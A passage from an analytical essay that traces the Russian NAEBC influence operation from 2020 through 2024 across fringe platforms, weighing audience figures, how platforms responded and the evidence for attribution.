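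The Godsin articles reversed NAEBC's method, with a fake writer and real editors. *Iran Didn't Need to Buy an American Newspaper* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that an Iranian operation did the same, using seven invented freelancers to place nearly 100 articles in at least 20 publications. Other operators steal a real journalist's name, which Maldita.es (2026) describes as a regular practice of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that also imitates news sites.

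### Do such operations still hire real people?

PBS News' *Well-known right-wing influencers duped to work for covert Russian operation* (2024) reports US prosecutors' allegations that Americans were still working for covert Russian operations in 2024. The case was much larger than NAEBC and involved commentators who already had big audiences.

The best evidence comes from leaked documents of a network formerly run by associates of Prigozhin and known internally as the Company. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) reports that the network now answers to Russia's foreign intelligence service and has recruited hundreds of journalists, mainly in Africa and Latin America. It often spent more than $300,000 a month placing articles. One reporter in the Central African Republic received $50 an article, NAEBC's lowest rate, but three articles earned him more than his usual monthly salary.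 He fled the country after his employers suspected him of being a mole and threatened his life, and then told his story publicly.

The larger sums in these documents may be exaggerated. The documents list payments of up to $3,100 for an article in Argentina. But when Forbidden Stories interviewed people at 15 outlets there, all denied taking Russian money. Two admitted that outsiders had paid them to publish the articles, though far less than the documents recorded. The network's agents may have inflated their results, or intermediaries may have kept part of the money.

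A site can also use real people's names by interviewing them. In November 2026, reporters published an analysis of hacked data from RRN, a Kremlin-backed news site that had approached hundreds of sympathetic commentators (Cristo, 2026, *Revealed*). More than 500 people from over 50 countries had given interviews, which were used in about 1,800 articles. *Russia Interviewed 500 Westerners to Fool You* (Coleman, 2026) reports the investigators' warning that appearing in the archive does not prove that someone knew who was behind the site.

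The Company's documents date from 2023 and 2024, and hackers broke into RRN in 2024, so there is much less evidence about hiring since then. The closest recent case is a fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies, some credited to the wrong scholars. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the site on social media. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the think tank at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

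## Whom did it reach on Parler and Gab, and what became of it?

NAEBC's first accounts on Gab and Parler date from the same month as its Twitter accounts, so it did not join those sites in response to being removed from the large platforms. It opened a second batch there in late August, at about the time LinkedIn and Twitter were starting to remove its accounts. *The Anatomy of a Washington Post Hit Piece*, an October 2020 article by Parler executive Amy Peikoff, dates the official Parler account to 25 August. A copy of the official Twitter account in Google's cache shows that it was still online on 26 August. The operators therefore set up their main Parler account before they lost the one on Twitter, though they may have expected to lose it.

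The operators had little following to lose on Twitter. The official account had gained 191 followers in six weeks. Leo's account posted one tweet and one retweet, and had one follower in late September. Another account was created in 2014 but posted nothing until 21 July 2020, when it began retweeting prominent right-wing Americans. Graphika suspected that the operators had taken it over from someone else.

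### How large was the audience?

By the end of September, NAEBC's accounts had about 14,000 followers on Parler and 3,000 on Gab. Graphika got these totals by adding up the followers of every account, so someone who followed the official account and three of the editors was counted four times. The official accounts were the largest, with around 4,000 followers on Parler and 1,200 on Gab. The number of different followers was therefore between about 4,000 and 14,000 on Parler, and between about 1,200 and 3,000 on Gab. I suspect both numbers were well below the maximum, since the personas constantly liked each other's posts and sought the same readers.

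Every NAEBC account also followed more accounts than followed it. Together they followed about 22,000 accounts on Parler and 11,000 on Gab, or roughly 1.6 for every follower on Parler and 3.7 on Gab. Graphika took this as a sign of follow-for-follow, in which people follow many accounts in the hope that they will follow back. Real users in tightly connected partisan communities do this too, so it does not prove that an account is fake. But it makes follower counts poor evidence of interest, because someone who follows back out of courtesy may never read a post.

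Other figures suggest that NAEBC reached few people on Parler. Peikoff wrote that posts by its official Parler account, which then had 4,700 followers, routinely got fewer than 1,000 impressions. Nimmo (2020) found in *Russian Narratives on Election Fraud* that the Parler accounts' posts about election fraud typically got fewer than ten reactions each.

Those posts made up most of what the accounts wrote directly about the election. On 26 September, Leo claimed that someone had dumped mail-in ballots and urged everyone to vote in person. Another post read "Don't let Democrats to cheat their way to the power!" The accounts kept this up until at least the end of October. They also accused Facebook, Twitter and Google of censoring conservatives, especially after Facebook and Twitter limited the spread of a New York Post story about emails said to come from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son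 Hunter. The operators invented very little of this. Nimmo found that the claims came from the United States and that the Americans making them reached far more people than the Russian accounts did.

Parler and Gab left the accounts up after Reuters and Graphika exposed the operation. About a dozen were still active in late October, but they achieved almost nothing in the extra month before the election. This weakens the objection that the operation was too young to judge when it was exposed, even though its newest account was then only 11 days old.

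### Should Parler have removed the accounts?

The Washington Post reported in October that Parler had kept the accounts online, and Peikoff wrote her article in reply. She called NAEBC's official account a "follow-for-follow spam account" that did not interest Parler's users. She added that if a few accounts with so little traction threatened the republic, "then things are much worse than I thought." Her figures agree with Graphika's and support her claim that traction was low, but they cover only the official account. That account grew from around 4,000 followers on 28 September to 4,700 about a week after the exposure, so the publicity evidently did not put people off following it.

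Peikoff's main argument was about due process. Parler's rules banned fraud, but the company would not remove anyone because of an accusation in a report. It wanted a complaint that a jury of Parler users could weigh, and she said neither Graphika nor the Post had accepted an invitation to submit one. She also wrote that Parler "was never contacted" and had not heard of NAEBC. Reuters had quoted a Parler spokeswoman in its original story, so the company had been in touch with at least one reporter. In context, Peikoff probably meant that the FBI had contacted other platforms but not Parler, which would be consistent with the Reuters story.

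Part of this defence is reasonable. The public could not check the best evidence of Russian control, and NAEBC's opinions were common on Parler. A platform that removed people whenever an outside company accused them would eventually silence real users.

Parler could have applied its own rule against fraud without deciding who ran NAEBC. Anyone could see the editors' computer-generated faces and the hurried clean-up of their profiles. Parler could also have checked its own records for signs that one team controlled the accounts, which a jury of users could not do. Low traction is a good reason not to panic about an account, but it has no bearing on whether the account is fraudulent. Besides spreading posts that got little attention, the personas used Parler to recruit writers.

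The researchers' best argument for removing the accounts is that the operators kept using some of them after they were exposed. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory found that some of the accounts exposed in 2020 were exposed again in 2021 and once more before the 2022 midterms. They also found that the operators had "a degree of persistence unavailable on most mainstream platforms". After each exposure, the operators could start again with the followers they already had.

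### Cartoons on Patriots.win

After the election, the operators continued on Patriots.win, a forum for Trump supporters. It was the successor to TheDonald, which Reddit had banned for encouraging violence against public officials. On 5 November 2020, two days after the vote, somebody created 19 accounts there in three hours. Menn reported that the accounts amplified Trump's false claims of a rigged election. Over the following months they also attacked Kamala Harris in racist terms, accused Biden of senility and paedophilia, and posted political cartoons that Graphika had not seen anywhere else.

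In June 2021 Graphika judged with medium confidence that NAEBC's operators ran these accounts. The new accounts and the old NAEBC ones on Gab and Parler had repeatedly posted the same unique material within minutes, and sometimes seconds, of each other. Graphika never treats shared content alone as strong evidence, because one group may be copying another. But here each set of accounts sometimes posted first, so a single team is much more likely than two groups rapidly copying each other.

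The forum's users were sometimes sceptical of the newcomers, and Graphika concluded that the campaign had failed to gain much traction. The cartoons seem to have done better than the rest. In 2022, Ronzaud and colleagues wrote that earlier cartoons had drawn "significant levels of engagement" from real online communities.

### Nora Berka returns for the midterms

Nora Berka's Gab account started posting again in August 2022 after a year of silence. According to The New York Times' *Russia Reactivates Its Trolls and Bots Ahead of Tuesday's Midterms* (2022), the account had more than 8,000 followers by November. None of the personas had more than 800 on Gab in September 2020, so its following had grown at least tenfold despite two public exposures. The profile no longer had a picture or a biography. Most posts still got little response, although one about the FBI received 43 reactions, 11 replies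 and 64 reposts.

The account mostly attacked Biden and other Democrats, but it had also started posting about the war in Ukraine. In September it posted a doctored photograph of President Zelensky as a pole dancer, with Biden showering him in dollar bills. It also complained that Biden wanted to spend billions more on Ukraine while working-class Americans struggled to afford food and petrol. Some Republican politicians and voters already objected to the aid on similar grounds, so it is very hard to isolate any influence the account had on this subject.

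From September, Berka repeatedly linked to a new website called Election Truth. It published articles almost daily under names such as "Truth4Ever" and "Laura", and listed its address as a café in Cotter, Arkansas, a town of 900 people. The café had closed, and the owners of the shop that replaced it told The New York Times that they knew nothing about the site. Brian Liston, an analyst at Recorded Future, said that somebody had registered the domain using Bitcoin and that the Gab accounts closely coordinated their links to the site. Recorded Future considered the site almost certainly part of the Russian campaign. If so, the operators had replaced NAEBC with another small news site, this time one that claimed to be based in America.

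The cartoons were missing when the main accounts resumed posting in August and September, according to a Graphika text quoted by The Daily Cartoonist. From 29 October, an account on Patriots.win shared six new ones in quick succession. They were signed "Schmitz", and Graphika could not tell whether the artist was invented or a real one whose work the operators had reused. The cartoons attacked Democrats in close races. One used racist motifs against Raphael Warnock, a Black senator from Georgia, and another falsely claimed that Tim Ryan, the Senate candidate in Ohio, would free all fentanyl dealers from prison. Ronzaud and colleagues found that this phase of the campaign had achieved "minimal traction".

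### Why Graphika became more confident

In December 2022, Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory described 35 accounts on Gab, Gettr, Parler and Truth Social. They now had high confidence that the accounts were linked to NAEBC's operators. The Record's *Russian trolls found manipulating audiences on Trump's Truth Social, new research finds* gives some of their reasons.

The core of the network was 19 accounts on Gab and 10 on Gettr. Five of the Gab accounts were already known from NAEBC. The other 14 had almost the same posting patterns as those five, promoted the same content and had very similar networks. In 2021 the analysts had relied mainly on matching posts, but this time several kinds of evidence, including technical indicators, supported the same conclusion.

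The operators also made mistakes. One account posted a Twitter screenshot in which the translation button was in Russian, so whoever took it had probably set their computer or Twitter account to Russian. Another captioned a cartoon "This is how partial embargo looks like", leaving out an article, a common error in NAEBC's early writing. The accounts also shared links to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which calls itself a human rights organisation and says Prigozhin helped found it.

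The high confidence applies to the connection between these accounts and NAEBC, not to the connection with the IRA. The Russian button is good evidence of a Russian-speaking operator, but it does not show who the operator worked for. The links to Prigozhin's foundation are more specific, although a sympathiser could have shared them. Together, the button and the links make the IRA attribution more plausible than it was in 2020.

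### The fake Kid Rock and Donald Trump Jr.

The network's audience had also grown. *Russian trolls duped Donald Trump Jr. with a fake Kid Rock account* (Hearing, 2022) reports about 33,000 unique followers across Truth Social, Gab and Gettr. The 2020 total was about 17,000, counting repeated followers, so the operators had at least doubled their following, with roughly three times as many accounts. The Record reports that thousands of the followers on Gab were real users, but most of them belonged to a dense cluster of people who already followed one another, which Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory called an echo chamber.

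Occasionally, real people spread one of the operation's posts to a much larger audience, which researchers call a breakout. The best-known case began with a Gettr account that impersonated the musician Kid Rock. It posted that "Domestic oil is the new ivermectin", comparing American oil to a drug that many people wrongly believed could cure COVID-19, and claimed that the authorities were withholding the oil to prolong a crisis. Donald Trump Jr., the former president's son, posted a screenshot of this on Instagram with the caption "yup".

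CyberScoop cites an October 2022 New York Times report that at least 69 million people had joined alternative platforms, and that false claims often started there with few shares before reaching millions of people on sites such as Facebook. Follower counts do not measure this spread, so they may understate how many people saw the network's best-performing posts.

Yet people who saw the post were not necessarily persuaded by it. Trump Jr.'s caption suggests that he already agreed with the message, and many of his followers had probably heard similar claims. Nobody measured their views on oil before and after they saw the post, and no known study of this network has made the comparison needed to show persuasion, between people who saw the post and similar people who did not. The screenshot credited Kid Rock, so it did little to build an audience for the operators' other accounts. The episode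 does show that the operators could write a line that a prominent American was happy to repeat, as long as it appeared to come from a celebrity.

Tyler Williams, Graphika's director of investigations, told The Record that the operators "mostly scream into an echo chamber". They occasionally reached a wider audience but struggled to gain lasting reach, though they publicly claimed otherwise. Those claims were probably part of the operation. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory concluded that the operators were deliberately exploiting fears of foreign interference, a tactic known as perception hacking. If Americans believe Russian trolls are swaying their elections, they may lose trust in the results even when hardly anyone has read the trolls' posts. This is a good reason to publish audience figures whenever such an operation is exposed.

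### After Prigozhin's death

Prigozhin led an armed mutiny in Russia in June 2023 and died that August. His media company closed soon after the mutiny, and the IRA reportedly closed too, but the NAEBC accounts stayed active. Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023) reports that they turned to the next presidential election within two weeks of the first primary debate, which was also in August. They focused particularly on at least one swing state, which Microsoft did not name.

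The accounts were still active the following spring, when Google's security company Mandiant reviewed three campaigns linked to Prigozhin. In *Life After Death?*, Wahlstrom, Mainor and Kapellmann Zafra (2024) found less activity than before the 2022 midterms, but about as much as just before Prigozhin's downfall. The accounts supported Trump's candidacy, questioned the 2020 result, described Ukraine's war effort as futile and occasionally praised Vladimir Putin. Mandiant thought it unlikely that the Russian government had overlooked such well-established campaigns or been unable to stop them, at least where they operated from Russia. This suggests that the authorities tolerated NAEBC's operators, but it is not evidence that the authorities directed them. Mandiant said it could not see enough to tell who was managing the surviving campaigns.

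The platforms' policies probably help to explain why the accounts survived. Google took more than 400 actions against IRA-linked campaigns in 2023 and saw no significant activity from Prigozhin's organisations on its services after his death. On Gab, however, Leo's old account reappeared in January 2024 after three years without visible activity, according to Recorded Future's *Malign Influence Threats Mount Ahead of US 2024 Elections* (2024). It still had the name "Man From the Alps" and the handle LeopoldNAEBC. Another linked account, "Trump Girl", was also posting claims of election fraud and support for Trump.

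This makes Gab's explanation look weak. In December 2022 its founder, Andrew Torba, said that if law enforcement had told Gab about the activity, "we would have investigated and taken action". Whether or not the FBI had told him, Graphika had by then published several reports on the network, and he was answering questions about the latest one. More than a year later, an account with the exposed site's name in its handle could still post.

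Recorded Future thought the remaining accounts were "potentially under new leadership" but did not say whose. By then other groups were much more important to Russian influence operations. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) found that the most prolific groups had ties to Russia's Presidential Administration, whereas in 2016 the main actors had been the intelligence services and the IRA. Some of Prigozhin's former associates now work for Russia's foreign intelligence service, but there is no known evidence that NAEBC's operators are among them.

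Recorded Future's August 2024 report is the latest known publication to identify active NAEBC accounts. Russian operations continued, and Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, reported that Kremlin-backed groups were reviving tactics from earlier elections. It is not known whether the people behind the Leo and Nora Berka accounts were still among them. The lack of later reports is weak evidence that they had stopped, since Berka's account had come back after one year and Leo's after three.
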